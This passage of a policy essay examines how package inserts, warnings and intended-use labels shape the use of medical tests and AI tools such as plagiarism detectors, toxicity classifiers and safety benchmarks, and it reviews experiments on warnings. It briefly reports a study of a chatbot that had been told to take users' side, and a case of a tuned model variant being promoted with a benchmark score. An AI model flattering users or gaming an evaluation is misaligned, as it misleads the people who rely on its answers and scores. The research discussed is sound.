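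The tests did perform worse in people without symptoms. In autumn 2020, CDC and university researchers compared one antigen test with a laboratory test on 1,098 pairs of swabs from two Wisconsin campuses. The antigen test found 80% of infections in people with symptoms but 41% in people without. Its specificity was above 98% in both groups. Even so, 14 of the 21 positive results in people without symptoms were false, because only 2% of that group were infected.

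Whether this made the off-label use a mistake depends on the alternative. A nursing home with no quick laboratory service had to choose between a test that missed more than half of infections and no test at all. Screening could be worthwhile if staff tested often and confirmed positive results, but harmful if they stopped wearing masks after a single negative result. The label gave only the approved population, so a manager could not use it to judge which of these plans was sensible.

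FDA authorised some antigen tests for repeated screening in 2021. In November 2022, it told makers to revise their instructions so that people without symptoms would test at least three times over five days. The labels then covered what had been a common off-label use, and the repeat tests made up for some of the lost sensitivity.

The rule CMS restored also has a gap. CMS normally counts testing people without symptoms as a modification of the test, which the laboratory must validate. But if the instructions refer to "individuals suspected of COVID-19 by their healthcare provider", CMS does not count it as a modification, because the provider decides whom to suspect. Laboratories can therefore have different obligations for two equally accurate tests that differ by one phrase in their instructions. An AI detector offered for "essays that an instructor suspects" would leave the same gap,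 since an instructor could suspect the whole class.

### Kits sold for research only

The Code of Federal Regulations lets a company ship a test that is still in the laboratory research phase without the full package insert, provided the company does not present it as an effective diagnostic test and prominently prints the statement "For Research Use Only. Not for use in diagnostic procedures." This statement plainly warns against using the test's results to decide a patient's care.

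Companies also have an incentive to abuse the exemption, because printing the statement lets them avoid the cost of FDA review while selling to customers who they know will test patients. In a June 2010 letter to Illumina, which makes equipment for reading DNA, FDA said the company was knowingly supplying a research-only chip to 23andMe and deCODE Genetics. Both sold health-related genetic results to the public.

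A laboratory that buys a research-only product is in a different position from its seller, because it may use the product as an ingredient in its own test, which it must then validate. The research-only label is therefore ambiguous in practice. A hospital laboratory that ignores it may be working carefully and lawfully.

FDA has had trouble deciding how much responsibility to put on the seller. Its 2011 draft guidance said that companies should not sell research-only products to laboratories they knew would use them for diagnosis. Companies and laboratories objected that this would cut off supplies for many established tests, and the final guidance of November 2013 dropped the recommendation. FDA now looks at all the circumstances of a sale, such as advertising that mentions patients or technical help with validating a clinical test. As with the general rule on intended use, a seller's knowledge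 of what its customers do is not enough by itself to show that a product is intended for diagnosis.

The label alone did little to restrain 23andMe. The company stopped selling health reports to new US customers in December 2013, after FDA sent it a formal warning, and resumed in 2015 with a test that FDA had authorised. Laboratories gained an alternative to research-only products in November 2013, when FDA cleared a version of Illumina's sequencing machine for clinical use. There seems to be no public count of how many patients' results still depend on research-only products.

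### Unconfirmed drug screens

American hospitals often run urine drug screens on women about to give birth. Like Accurature's cup, these screens give only preliminary results. Hospitals have nonetheless passed unconfirmed positives to child-welfare agencies, which can take a newborn from its parents within days.

The Marshall Project, a news organisation that covers criminal justice, investigated the practice in 2024. In one case, child-welfare workers in California took a baby from a mother who had eaten a salad with poppy seeds shortly before giving birth. The reporters found no state that required hospitals to confirm a positive screen before reporting it.

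Skipping confirmation is only one of the mistakes in such cases. A label that said only "confirm all positives" would not have protected this mother, because poppy seeds can contain morphine. Mass spectrometry might well have confirmed that morphine was present, but it would not have shown that she had taken a drug. The other mistakes are setting the cutoff so low that it picks up traces from food, and using a urine test to decide whether a parent is able to care for a child, which it can't show.

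Federal workplace testing deals with all three problems. Under the rules for government employees and many transport workers, a laboratory must confirm a positive screen by a second method. A doctor then asks the worker about prescriptions and other innocent explanations before the employer receives a verified positive. In 1998, the government also raised the screening cutoff for opiates from 300 to 2,000 nanograms per millilitre, largely because of poppy seeds. These rules bind the people who order and use the test, whatever the insert contains.

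New mothers have no equivalent nationwide protection. Federal law instead requires states that accept certain child-protection grants to have policies for notifying the authorities about newborns affected by drugs. Hospitals seldom suffer for reporting too much but may be blamed if they fail to report and a child is later hurt, so a test's package insert does little to restrain their staff.

The courts have limited the use of hospital tests by the police. In *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), the Supreme Court considered a public hospital that had tested pregnant patients for cocaine and given positive results to the police. It held that testing patients to gather evidence for the police, without a warrant or their consent, was an unreasonable search. The ruling depended on consent and the purpose of the testing, and did not require hospitals to confirm screening results.

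Students accused based on an AI detector's result are in some ways closer to these mothers than to federal employees, although only the mothers have a laboratory that can run a better test. In both cases, the maker has disclaimed the use, the institution has its own reasons to act, and the person accused often learns of the result only after somebody has acted on it.

### Gaps in the record

The government stopped collecting its best data on waived testing just as the practice was spreading. Scott reports in *The Labs No One Inspects* that in 2016 CMS ended its yearly visits to 2% of waived sites to focus on laboratories where doctors use microscopes. James Nichols, a pathology professor at Vanderbilt University, told Scott that the latest studies were about 15 years old.

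The American Association for Clinical Chemistry, a professional body for laboratory scientists, has asked CMS to resume the visits. Its *Modernization of CLIA* adds that nobody has ever done a comprehensive study of testing at these sites. There were about 105,000 such sites when the 2002–2004 survey ended. In October 2024 there were 255,549, or 81% of all US laboratories under the programme (Brandush, 2024, *CMS CLIA Update*).

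A rule published in the Federal Register in December 2023 also lets CMS fine waived sites, require plans of correction and monitor sites in person. Previously, CMS could only suspend, limit or revoke a site's certificate, according to the Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *Final Rule* notice. Medicare pays only for tests at sites with a valid certificate, so those penalties could be severe for a small clinic, and CMS may have been reluctant to use them over a missing insert.

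Someone still has to discover the lapse, and CMS listed no routine visits to waived sites in its *Fiscal Year (FY) 2025 Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA) Budget Call Letter* (2024). CMS asked states to plan for about 8,326 regular inspections of laboratories that run more complex tests, along with follow-up visits and checks on accredited laboratories. It also budgeted for 299 inspections in response to complaints, but patients are unlikely to complain that a clinic skipped its quality control, because they see only the result.

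## What makers of AI tools declare, and how the tools are used

The makers of AI detectors already publish much of what a package insert would contain, including warnings against relying on a score alone. The table compares current statements by Turnitin, GPTZero and Pangram. The Pangram column draws on the company's *AI detection for educators*, a sales page for schools.

| | Turnitin | GPTZero | Pangram |
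|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | Aims for under 1% of fully human documents | Aims for 1% on writing by English learners | Claims 1 in 10,000 |
| Relying on a score | Not as the sole basis for adverse action against a student | "should not be used to punish students" | Not as the sole basis for academic penalties |
| Difficult texts | Short texts, lists, tables and code | Short, heavily edited or highly procedural texts | Texts under 50 words |

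GPTZero's warning is the strictest and sounds like a contraindication. But on the same help page, which it updated in October 2026, the company recommends that educators treat the results as one of many pieces in a holistic assessment of a student's work. An instructor who has a high score and some other evidence can't tell from this advice whether the score may count towards a penalty. GPTZero also discloses that most of its training data is English prose by adults. Many teachers who use detectors teach children, but the help page gives no separate error rate for children.

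Pangram's page is less consistent. Its headline tells teachers to "Grade with certainty", and a section on accuracy promises "No More False Accusations". In the answers to common questions further down, Pangram calls detection "a decision-support tool, not a disciplinary weapon". Pangram's *What to do when a student submission is flagged as AI* compares a flag to a metal detector's alarm, which leads to a search and not to prison. A teacher who reads only the headline would get nearly the opposite advice. Under a rule like FDA's on intended use, a regulator could treat the headline as evidence of what Pangram intends, regardless of the answers below it.

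The false positive rate also depends on the kind of writing, as Emi (2025), who works for the company, explains in *All About False Positives in AI Detectors*. If a rate of 1 in 10,000 held for a college's essays and the detector caught 99% of AI text, about 99% of the essays it flagged would be AI-written, even where AI wrote only 1% of all the essays. The outside tests described earlier used too few human-written passages to confirm such a low rate.

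Even a correct flag from an AI detector does not prove misconduct. University of Technology Sydney's *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* (2026) points out that a high score may reflect AI use that the student disclosed. Whether the student broke a rule depends on what the instructor allowed, which the detector doesn't measure. Better accuracy would not remove this limitation, so the label of every detector sold to schools should arguably state it.

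### Acting on a score

Detectors are common in American schools. Fortune (2026) reports that 43% of surveyed public school teachers of grades 6 to 12 used them regularly and another 27% had tried them. The Independent's *Who loses when AI detection tools fail?* attributes the 43% figure to the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, and dates it to the 2024–25 school year. The figures don't cover how the teachers used the scores.

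Australian Catholic University is the largest documented case of a university relying on AI detectors. *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025) used internal documents to report that the university registered nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The university called these figures "substantially overstated" but would not say how many students it had wrongly accused. It said that it dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation, and that it immediately dismissed any case in which Turnitin's score was the only evidence.

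The emails and documents that Bergin describes suggest that staff regularly relied on the score alone. When a paramedic student asked for more evidence, the university sent back the same essay without the detector's highlighting. Staff also asked students for handwritten notes and internet search histories to show that they had not used AI. The university says it has stopped this practice.

Turnitin had already published its warning, and the university's own documents show that it knew of problems with the detector for more than a year before dropping it in March 2025. Missing information was not the main fault. But following the warning might not have prevented all of the harm. One nursing student waited six months for the university to clear her. Her transcript was marked "results withheld" in the meantime, and she believes this is partly why she missed out on a graduate job. The investigation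 was consistent with Turnitin's advice to apply further scrutiny after a high score. She was harmed by how the university ran it, which Turnitin's warning does not address.

Washington State University has published a rare figure on AI detector results being used without confirmation. Its hearing board found students not responsible in 33% of the AI cases it heard between 2023 and 2025, because the detector's result came without supporting evidence. *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection Software* (2026) gives this as one reason the university stopped using Turnitin's detector. Another is that only instructors see the report, so a student can't raise a problem before the instructor does.

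Instructors apparently brought these cases despite Turnitin's warning and a university policy against using a detector as sole evidence. The board applied the policy and rejected them. An appeal panel could use an intended-use label in the same way. The 33% does not mean that a third of the accused students were innocent, since some may have used AI without leaving other evidence. It also excludes students who accepted a penalty without a hearing, whose cases may have been weaker or stronger.

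Similarly, an instructor at the University at Buffalo accused a student over three assignments because of Turnitin's findings, and she cleared herself. ABA Journal's *AI detection tools might not be the answer just yet* quotes the university as saying that instructors must have additional evidence to prove such a case. That rule protected her from a finding of misconduct, but she still had to answer the accusation.

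There is less evidence from workplaces. Gizmodo, a technology news site, reported in 2024 that freelance writers had lost work after clients' detectors flagged their writing. A client who stops sending assignments usually doesn't have to give reasons or hear an appeal, so a maker's disclaimer helps a freelancer even less than it helps a student.

### Courts and ombudsmen

In January 2026, a New York court annulled Adelphi University's finding that a first-year student, Orion Newby, had used AI to write a history essay. According to *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026), Newby, who has autism, wrote the essay with help from a tutor in a university support programme. The professor gave it a zero, then met Newby three days later and filed a misconduct report the same day, citing a Turnitin score of 100%. Newby denied using AI to write the essay and submitted results from two other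 detectors, which both put the chance of AI writing at 0%. The university ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop and rejected his appeal.

Turnitin says that its detector is mainly for prompting conversations, but in this case the conversation came after the grade. The university defended the score in court and, according to Newsday, called Turnitin "reliable, accurate and an important tool" and said that the professor had also relied on experience and the essay's content.

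Newby won because the university broke its own rules. Marber faulted it for not letting Newby bring an adviser, ignoring the two other detector results, and letting the official who issued the finding also decide the appeal. The professor had also later emailed Newby to encourage a challenge to the finding, which Marber thought undermined the accusation. The court did not decide whether the detector was accurate, and its opinion does not mention Turnitin's disclaimer, so the case is weak evidence that courts will enforce a maker's warning.

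By contrast, the Minnesota Court of Appeals in February 2026 upheld the University of Minnesota's expulsion of Haishan Yang, a doctoral student, for using AI on an exam. Brown (2026), in *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal*, reports that the hearing panel did not rely on AI detection, although the university had admitted an AI-probability score as evidence over Yang's objection. The panel instead credited the graders' ability to recognise AI writing, and pointed to irrelevant sources, missing citations and inconsistent testimony.

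The panel looked for other evidence, as detector makers recommend. However, some of that evidence was human judgment of whether the text looked AI-written. People vary widely in how well they can judge this, and nobody publishes error rates for grading committees. A rule that requires other evidence therefore improves decisions only if that evidence is good.

A lawsuit against Yale University may test the question more directly. Yale suspended an executive MBA student over an exam that, according to his complaint, GPTZero had flagged, and he sued in February 2025. Crowell & Moring's *Ivy League Lawsuit Centers on Alleged Impermissible Use of AI in Academia* describes his allegations, including that the detection software was biased. Archer & Greiner's *When the Algorithm Is Wrong* notes that courts have not yet settled how far an institution is liable when it acts on a flawed algorithm without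 direct evidence of misconduct.

In England and Wales, students can complain to an ombudsman, the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA). The OIA's *Casework note* puts the burden of proof on the university and says it is important that decision-makers "understand the strengths and limitations of detection software". This comes close to requiring users to know what is on the label, although the OIA doesn't require makers to supply one.

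The OIA applied this principle to an international student whom Turnitin's detector had flagged. The OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025) explains that the university had not considered whether the detector might be less reliable for people writing in a second language. The university had also claimed that the student admitted in an interview to using AI to translate and paraphrase, when the transcript showed only that the student had looked up synonyms on Google. The OIA told the university to consider the allegations again, but accepted the university's separate finding that the student had colluded with someone else.

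A better label could help in a case like this. Bias against second-language writers varies by detector, so a panel trying to follow the OIA's advice would need bias figures for Turnitin's detector on essays of the relevant length, preferably from someone other than Turnitin.

In another complaint, the panel used other evidence as well as the detector but still treated the student unfairly. It compared an autistic student's essay with earlier work without letting the student see all of the comparisons, and did not properly consider the student's planning notes. OIA upheld the complaint, and the university then found no misconduct. A label requiring other evidence would not have helped, because the panel already had some and handled it badly.

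Cases like these can't show how common misuse is. The OIA says it still receives few complaints about AI, even though universities report more misconduct cases of this kind, and suggests that students may be less likely to complain when the penalty is light. Journalists hear mostly from students who say they are innocent, and a student who accepts a lower mark may never appear in any record. To estimate the rate, researchers would need a sample of all flagged essays, a record of what each instructor did next, and an independent way of knowing who wrote them. There seems to be no survey of AI detectors comparable even to the one of waived medical tests.

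### Keeping the detector or dropping it

The University of Melbourne kept Turnitin's detector but restricted how staff may use it. Staff must have additional evidence before they report misconduct, and the university's guidance tells them that a high score "is not proof that academic misconduct has taken place". The students' union says that after the detector arrived in 2023, staff made many allegations based only on its score. The union told Farrago, the student magazine, that staff training and policy reforms in 2025 had improved matters, but it still considers the detector too unreliable to be the only basis for raising a concern.

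The union has no obvious reason to flatter the university, so its account is fairly good evidence that practice improved. Turnitin's warning alone had not produced that improvement. But the union gave no figures, and practice may have improved because staff became more familiar with the detector over two years.

The University of Oxford endorses no AI detector for academic decisions, citing both accuracy and procedural fairness (*The question of AI detection*). Washington State and Australian Catholic University removed the product. Staff there can no longer use the university's own copy, but they can still paste an essay into a free detector, which may be less accurate. A university that cancels its licence therefore still needs a rule about using detector results as evidence.

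### Perspective and other classifiers

Jigsaw says Perspective, which scores comments for toxicity, is meant to help human moderators, give commenters feedback as they write, and help readers sort through discussions. It warns against fully automated moderation and against using the scores to judge individuals. The gaming platform FACEIT came close to doing both, since a human reviewed a player's penalty only if the player appealed. Jigsaw publicised FACEIT's use of Perspective, so customers had reason to think Jigsaw approved of it.

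AI researchers also used Perspective to measure the toxicity of language models. Gehman and colleagues (2020) introduced *RealToxicityPrompts*, a benchmark of 100,000 sentence openings from the web. A model continues each opening 25 times, and Perspective scores the continuations. The main results are the highest score for each opening, averaged across all openings, and the share of openings with at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or more. Many later papers used the same method to compare models or to claim that a new technique made a model less toxic.

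Neither of Jigsaw's two warnings covers this use, which may be reasonable for a rough comparison but becomes less reasonable as models improve. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl et al., 2021) reports how people rated text from models that had been modified to be less toxic. After strong modifications, the raters often disagreed with Perspective's high scores, as expected given the lower base rate of toxic text. The modifications improved the toxicity scores but also made the models worse at handling text about minority groups and text in their dialects, which a developer who looked only at the scores would have missed.

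Jigsaw also retrains Perspective from time to time, so scores from different years may not be comparable. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon et al., 2023) used a newer version to rescore the models in HELM, a large benchmark run by Stanford, and the ranking changed. Researchers who copied older scores from published papers could have reached the wrong conclusion about which model was less toxic. A version number on every score would have revealed the mismatch, so this is a better case for labelling than most of the detector cases. Jigsaw has announced that the service will end after 2026, and researchers will then be unable to rescore old text with it.

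Model cards for newer safety classifiers are often specific. Meta warns in its card for Llama Guard 3 that judging defamation, intellectual property or election claims may require up-to-date facts, and it recommends more complex systems where those hazards matter most. IBM restricts its Granite Guardian 3 models to yes-or-no answers in a set format, and says it trained and tested them only on English. OpenAI recommends classifying content, not chatting with users, with gpt-oss-safeguard, which applies a policy the customer writes. OpenAI adds that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard.

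Developers can learn a lot from these statements about which inputs are suitable, but very little about which decisions are. The statements generally don't cover whether a flag is good enough to justify refusing a request, banning an account or calling the police. Anyone can download these models and run them privately, so it is hard to know how often companies go beyond the stated limits. Unlike a student, a user whose message a classifier blocks may not know that the classifier exists.

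### Claims about evaluations

An evaluation result can mislead when a company uses it to promote a product other than the one tested. In April 2025, Meta promoted its Llama 4 Maverick model with a high score from LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. The score belonged to an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation. When LMArena later ranked the version Meta had released to the public, it placed much lower. Meta's announcement described the tested model as an experimental chat version, but LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena also changed its policies.

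Safety scores can also mislead. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general ability, and found that more capable models scored higher on many of the benchmarks. A company could therefore train a more capable model and present its higher score as progress on safety, even if it had done no safety work. They did not measure how often companies do this.

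MLCommons, an industry association that runs AI benchmarks, tries to control such claims by contract and trademark. Its AILuminate benchmark measures how often a chatbot gives unsafe answers to prompts in specific categories of hazard. MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* set out what companies may say about the results:

- A company may publish only official results, which MLCommons produces and posts on its own website. It may use the practice tests internally if it labels the results as unofficial.
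- Anyone who states a grade must name the exact system, the language, the benchmark and its version, and give the date on which they looked up the result.
- Companies may compare a result only with others from the same version and language of AILuminate, and never with a different benchmark.
- Anyone who combines several AILuminate scores must list each one and explain the method, and may not call the combination official.
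- Statements must be "clear and correct", and must not imply that MLCommons endorses the product.

These terms are a privately enforced limit on use, in some ways stricter than the rules for diagnostic tests. US law lets a company compare its test with a competitor's if the comparison is truthful. The requirement to name the exact system would also have directly addressed the problem with Llama 4. MLCommons invites the public to report violations, but it is unclear how often it acts on these reports.

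The terms forbid researchers from publishing a practice test result that shows a product is less safe than its official grade suggests, even though buyers might need exactly that information. The ban on comparisons also makes it harder to check AILuminate against other benchmarks. MLCommons bears little risk if its benchmark is flawed, because it supplies the tests "as is" and disclaims liability for how people use the results.

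The guidelines also don't control how customers use the grades, since they cover only what companies say. A grade of "Very Good" means that a chatbot gave fewer than half as many unsafe answers as a set of reference models, but a bank may assume it means the chatbot is safe enough to give financial advice. Even when a company quotes the grade with every required detail, readers may not know that it is a relative measure or that it covers only certain hazards. Requiring a short explanation next to the grade would probably help more than requiring the date on which somebody looked it up.

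### Model cards and evaluation reports

Voluntary labels for AI models date mainly from *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019), which proposed a format with nine sections. One section covers intended use, including intended users and out-of-scope uses. Others cover the test data, accuracy for different groups of people, and any remaining warnings. One of the paper's two examples, a card for Perspective's toxicity model, already included both of Jigsaw's warnings.

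Developers adopted the format widely but filled it in unevenly. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. About 74% of the cards described the model's training, but only about 17% had a section on its limitations, and even fewer had one on evaluation. Developers mostly documented what other developers need to reuse a model and left out information a cautious buyer would want.

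Many models on Hugging Face are experiments that nobody uses for serious decisions, so the average card is not a fair guide to commercial products. The most downloaded models were also more likely to have a card. Still, the typical model in the audit had no statement of its limits, whereas Turnitin gave its customers a warning that some ignored. A legal duty to declare limitations would therefore change more for people who download models than for Turnitin's customers.

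Benchmarks have similar gaps. *BetterBench* (Reuel et al., 2024) checked 24 of them against 46 good practices. Most did not make their results easy to reproduce, and most did not report whether differences between scores were statistically significant. Without that information, a buyer comparing two models can't tell whether a difference of one or two points is due to chance.

Researchers have since proposed templates for reporting evaluations. *Eval Factsheets* (2025) is a questionnaire for people who design evaluations. It covers who made the evaluation and when, what it measures, what material it uses, how it works, and any evidence that it is reliable and valid. It is close to a package insert for a benchmark, and a designer could fill it in once for all users.

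*STREAM* (2025) is for the companies that run the tests, and starts with evaluations of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It draws on consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies, and includes a three-page template. A company that follows it describes the test and how it prompted the model, gives human scores for comparison, and explains how it interpreted the results. The company also states which results would have changed its conclusion. This is the nearest equivalent to a diagnostic cutoff, because a company that has said which score would worry it will find it harder to dismiss that score.

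## Experiments on whether warnings and labels change behaviour

Some instructors still accused students on a score alone after Turnitin published its warning. Nobody knows how many accusations there would have been without the warning, so these cases don't show that it had no effect. To measure the effect of a warning, researchers have to compare people who received it with people who did not, or compare behaviour before and after it. They have made such comparisons for medicines, home tests and AI advice.

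### Warnings on medicines

Cisapride, a drug for severe night-time heartburn, could cause deadly heart rhythms in people who had certain illnesses or took certain other drugs, such as the antibiotic erythromycin. In June 1998, the FDA announced that these patients should not take it. The new contraindications went into the drug's boxed warning, the most prominent kind of warning on a US drug label, and the manufacturer wrote to doctors about them.

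*Contraindicated use of cisapride* (Smalley, Shatin and colleagues, 2000) compared the year before the label change with the year after it at two managed care organisations and in a state Medicaid programme, which insures people on low incomes. The share of cisapride users who should not have been taking the drug fell from 26% to 24% at one organisation, from 30% to 28% at the other, and from 60% to 58% in Medicaid.

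*Drug Utilization of Cisapride and Contraindicated Drugs* (2000) found a larger effect in another managed care population, where the proportion of cisapride prescriptions that overlapped with a contraindicated drug fell by 30% after the same action. This is a relative change, which a drop from 10% to 7% would produce, so the two results are closer than they look. The second study counted only drug combinations, which a pharmacy's computer can detect. Smalley and colleagues also counted illnesses, such as heart disease, that a pharmacist may not know a customer has.

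By the end of 1999, there were 341 reports of abnormal heart rhythms associated with cisapride, including 80 deaths. Janssen agreed to end ordinary US sales in July 2000 and supply the drug only to patients who met set criteria (Pharmaceutical Online, *Janssen to Stop Marketing Cisapride*, 2000), a restriction that did not depend on doctors reading the label.

Cisapride was not unusual. Stacie Dusetzina and colleagues reviewed 49 studies published between 1990 and 2010 on FDA's boxed warnings, safety alerts and letters to doctors. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, they found that some warnings had a strong and immediate effect but many had a delayed effect or none. Warnings against prescribing two drugs together often took months or years to have an effect. Doctors tended to prescribe less of a drug when FDA asked them to monitor patients on it, but they did little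 extra monitoring in the long run.

Warnings against giving a drug to a particular group often worked better. *Many Federal drug risk alerts fail to achieve the recommended changes*, a government summary of the same review, gives the example of antipsychotics for elderly people with dementia. Such warnings often led to large decreases in use among the target group and modest decreases among patients who were not at risk.

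The wording and delivery of a warning also seem to matter. *Differential Impact of Two Risk Communications on Antipsychotic Prescribing* studied prescribing to older people with dementia in Scotland from 2001 to 2011. It found much stronger evidence of an effect from a 2004 warning than from a 2009 one, and notes that the two differed markedly in design and in how regulators sent them out. This fits earlier findings that warnings have more effect when they state clearly what the prescriber should do.

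Warnings probably also work better when people have an easy alternative. In the early 1980s, US health officials warned parents not to give aspirin to children with flu or chickenpox because of its link to Reye's syndrome, a rare disease that damages the brain and liver. Parents could use paracetamol instead. Reported cases fell from 555 in 1980 to about 100 in 1985. The FDA didn't make the warning compulsory on aspirin labels until 1986, so publicity must have caused much of the fall.

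A warning may not have to be new to work, although a new one can tell doctors something they don't know. In the managed care study of cisapride, the first warning, in February 1995, had no significant effect. The second, that October, was followed by a 15% reduction, and the largest reduction followed the 1998 warning. Dusetzina and colleagues also found that the FDA was most effective when it repeated a clear message over time.

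Some warnings changed behaviour too much. *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use Associated With US Food and Drug Administration* warnings reports that use of varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking, fell by 38% in Medicaid after the FDA warned of psychiatric side effects. The FDA removed the boxed warning in 2016, after a large trial found no significant increase in those effects. In the meantime, some smokers who might have quit with the drug presumably kept smoking.

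FDA added a boxed warning to antidepressants for young people because it wanted doctors to watch patients for suicidal thoughts. Howell's *The potential danger of unintended outcomes after FDA pediatric antidepressant warnings* reports that a 2024 systematic review found the warnings may instead have reduced mental health care and increased drug poisonings and suicide deaths. The evidence is observational, so other changes in the same years could account for part of these outcomes.

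Most of these studies have that weakness. *Prescribing Variation in General Practices in England* points out that simple before-and-after comparisons ignore existing trends and may therefore exaggerate a warning's effect. Studies that track prescribing over many months tend to find smaller or mixed effects. The cisapride study found almost no effect even with a method that tends to exaggerate effects, which makes its result more believable.

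### Tests that people use at home

FDA requires makers of some consumer tests to show that ordinary people understand the label. *Classification of the Cancer Predisposition Risk Assessment System* (2025) sets out the agency's rules for genetic tests of cancer risk that people can buy without a doctor. The rules date from FDA's 2018 decision on a 23andMe test for certain BRCA1 and BRCA2 mutations.

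The maker must recruit people of varied ages and education who have never used the test, give them a short lesson on genetic risk, and question them within a time limit. The questions cover the test's purpose, its limitations, the result, what to do next, and other factors that affect the result. The pass mark is 90% correct answers for each concept, although the FDA may accept a different standard for some.

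23andMe passed narrowly on at least one concept. A company filing reproduced by Innolitics gives average scores from 90.7% to 96.1%. 23andMe later reused the study to support a report on colorectal cancer risk, arguing that the key concepts had not changed.

A label can pass a comprehension test even if many readers miss something important. If 90% of people understand each of five concepts, and their mistakes are independent, only 59% understand all five. The true share is probably higher, because the same people tend to make several mistakes. Still, most AI tools face no such test, and a maker of AI detectors could run one on instructors quite cheaply.

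The study also measures only understanding. The label must include an instruction to confirm a result in a clinical setting before taking any medical action. 23andMe had to show that readers could pick the right answer about what to do, but not that customers followed the instruction.

Woloshin, Dewitt and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing How Consumers Interpret and Act on Results*, randomly assigned 360 American adults to read the FDA-authorised instructions for a home COVID-19 test, a redesigned version of similar length, or no instructions. Participants then imagined that they had just taken the test and said what they would do. Skipping quarantine after a negative result was unsafe for anyone who had symptoms or had been near an infected person, because the test misses many infections. The table shows the share who chose wrongly after a negative result.

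| Mistake | FDA-authorised text | Redesigned text | No instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing to quarantine when at high risk | 33% | 14% | 24% |
| Quarantining needlessly when at low risk | 31% | 22% | 10% |

The authorised text looks worse than no text, but those differences could be due to chance. The gap between the authorised and redesigned texts for people at high risk is more convincing. It suggests that a regulator can approve an accurate label that still guides decisions poorly. The choices were hypothetical, though, and people would find it harder to stay at home for days than to say they would.

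Better instructions may also have only a short-lived effect. *Adequacy of Serial Self-performed SARS-CoV-2 Rapid Antigen Detection Testing* compared a manufacturer's guide with one that the researchers had rewritten to address common errors. At the first workplace session, with 278 people, those with the rewritten guide had about 14 times the odds of reading sample results correctly. By the second session the groups showed no detectable difference, perhaps because the others had learned through practice. The rewritten guide did not noticeably improve how well people followed the procedure's critical steps.

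*Characteristics Influencing Adherence to SARS-CoV-2 Serial Antigen Testing* (McGarity, Pollack and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of whether people follow a test's instructions. It covers the FDA's advice, first issued in August 2022, to repeat a negative antigen test after 48 hours. The researchers examined the records of 2.19 million patients who tested negative at pharmacies and other sites in a government programme. Of these patients, 98% had no second test on record, and fewer than 1% had one that met the instructions.

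More patients must have retested than the data show, because the data leave out tests taken at home or at another pharmacy chain. But the researchers estimate that even if one in five patients had retested at home, about two million episodes would have had no follow-up. Adherence declined over time. Patients who had recently been near an infected person had nearly twice the odds of following the advice, so a sense of personal risk may matter more than knowing the rule. Skipping the second test had consequences, because a quarter of the people with symptoms who took one tested positive.

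### Advice from AI systems

People over-rely on an AI system when they accept its wrong advice, and under-rely on it when they reject its correct advice. A good label would reduce one of these errors by more than it increases the other.

People often rely too much on AI suggestions. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people with AI help on 122 questions where the AI had low confidence. They adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. Those who rejected a wrong suggestion still answered correctly only 29% of the time, because they had to find the right answer themselves.

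Publishing a system's accuracy could add to the problem. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) notes that in earlier experiments, accuracy information could increase reliance on a system, while expressions of uncertainty could reduce it. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Ming Yin and colleagues, 2019) found that stated accuracy affects trust, but that the effect depends on how accurate the system proves to be in use. Instructors seldom learn who really wrote an essay, so they have little experience against which to check the accuracy stated on a label.

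Information about an AI's weak areas seems more useful. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) reports experiments in which people received short descriptions of the cases where an AI did well or badly. The experiments had 225 participants and covered fake reviews, satellite images and birds. The descriptions could make people's final decisions more accurate by helping them spot the AI's failures and rely on it more where it did well.

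Chiang and Yin (2021), in *You'd Better Stop!*, found that people relied on a model more when the data differed from its training data. Making people aware that a model may perform worse on such data reduced this over-reliance. This supports stating a limitation such as "not tested on laboratory reports" on a label, provided that the instructor remembers it when a laboratory report arrives.

General warnings have been less effective. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a chatbot about a real personal conflict. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to take the user's side. Each participant saw either no banner, a banner identifying the chatbot as AI, a warning that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", or that warning plus a sentence about harm to relationships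 and well-being.

The simple AI notice had no detectable effect. The two fuller warnings slightly reduced trust in the chatbot, by between 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations, but neither significantly changed how much people believed they were in the right, or how willing they were to apologise or make amends. The trial does not rule out a small benefit, because the data are consistent with the fuller warnings reducing people's belief that they were right by up to about 0.2 standard deviations, and the researchers had set 0.15 as the smallest effect of interest. They measured everything straight after the chat, so the trial can't show whether the loss of trust lasted.

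Ibrahim and colleagues point out that labelling false news stories has reduced belief in them. Each of those labels applies to a particular claim, whereas the banner stayed the same whether or not the chatbot's last answer was sensible. People who see a banner all the time may also stop noticing it.

Warnings about a particular answer can reduce over-reliance. In *Dissenting Explanations* (2023), people classified 20 reviews with help from a model that was wrong about eight of them. When they saw an argument against the model's answer as well as one for it, they accepted significantly fewer of its wrong answers. Their overall accuracy did not change significantly, so they may also have rejected more of its correct answers.

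In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues report a more encouraging result. They asked 404 people medical questions, some with answers from an imaginary AI search engine. When the AI expressed uncertainty in the first person, people agreed with it less and answered more accurately.

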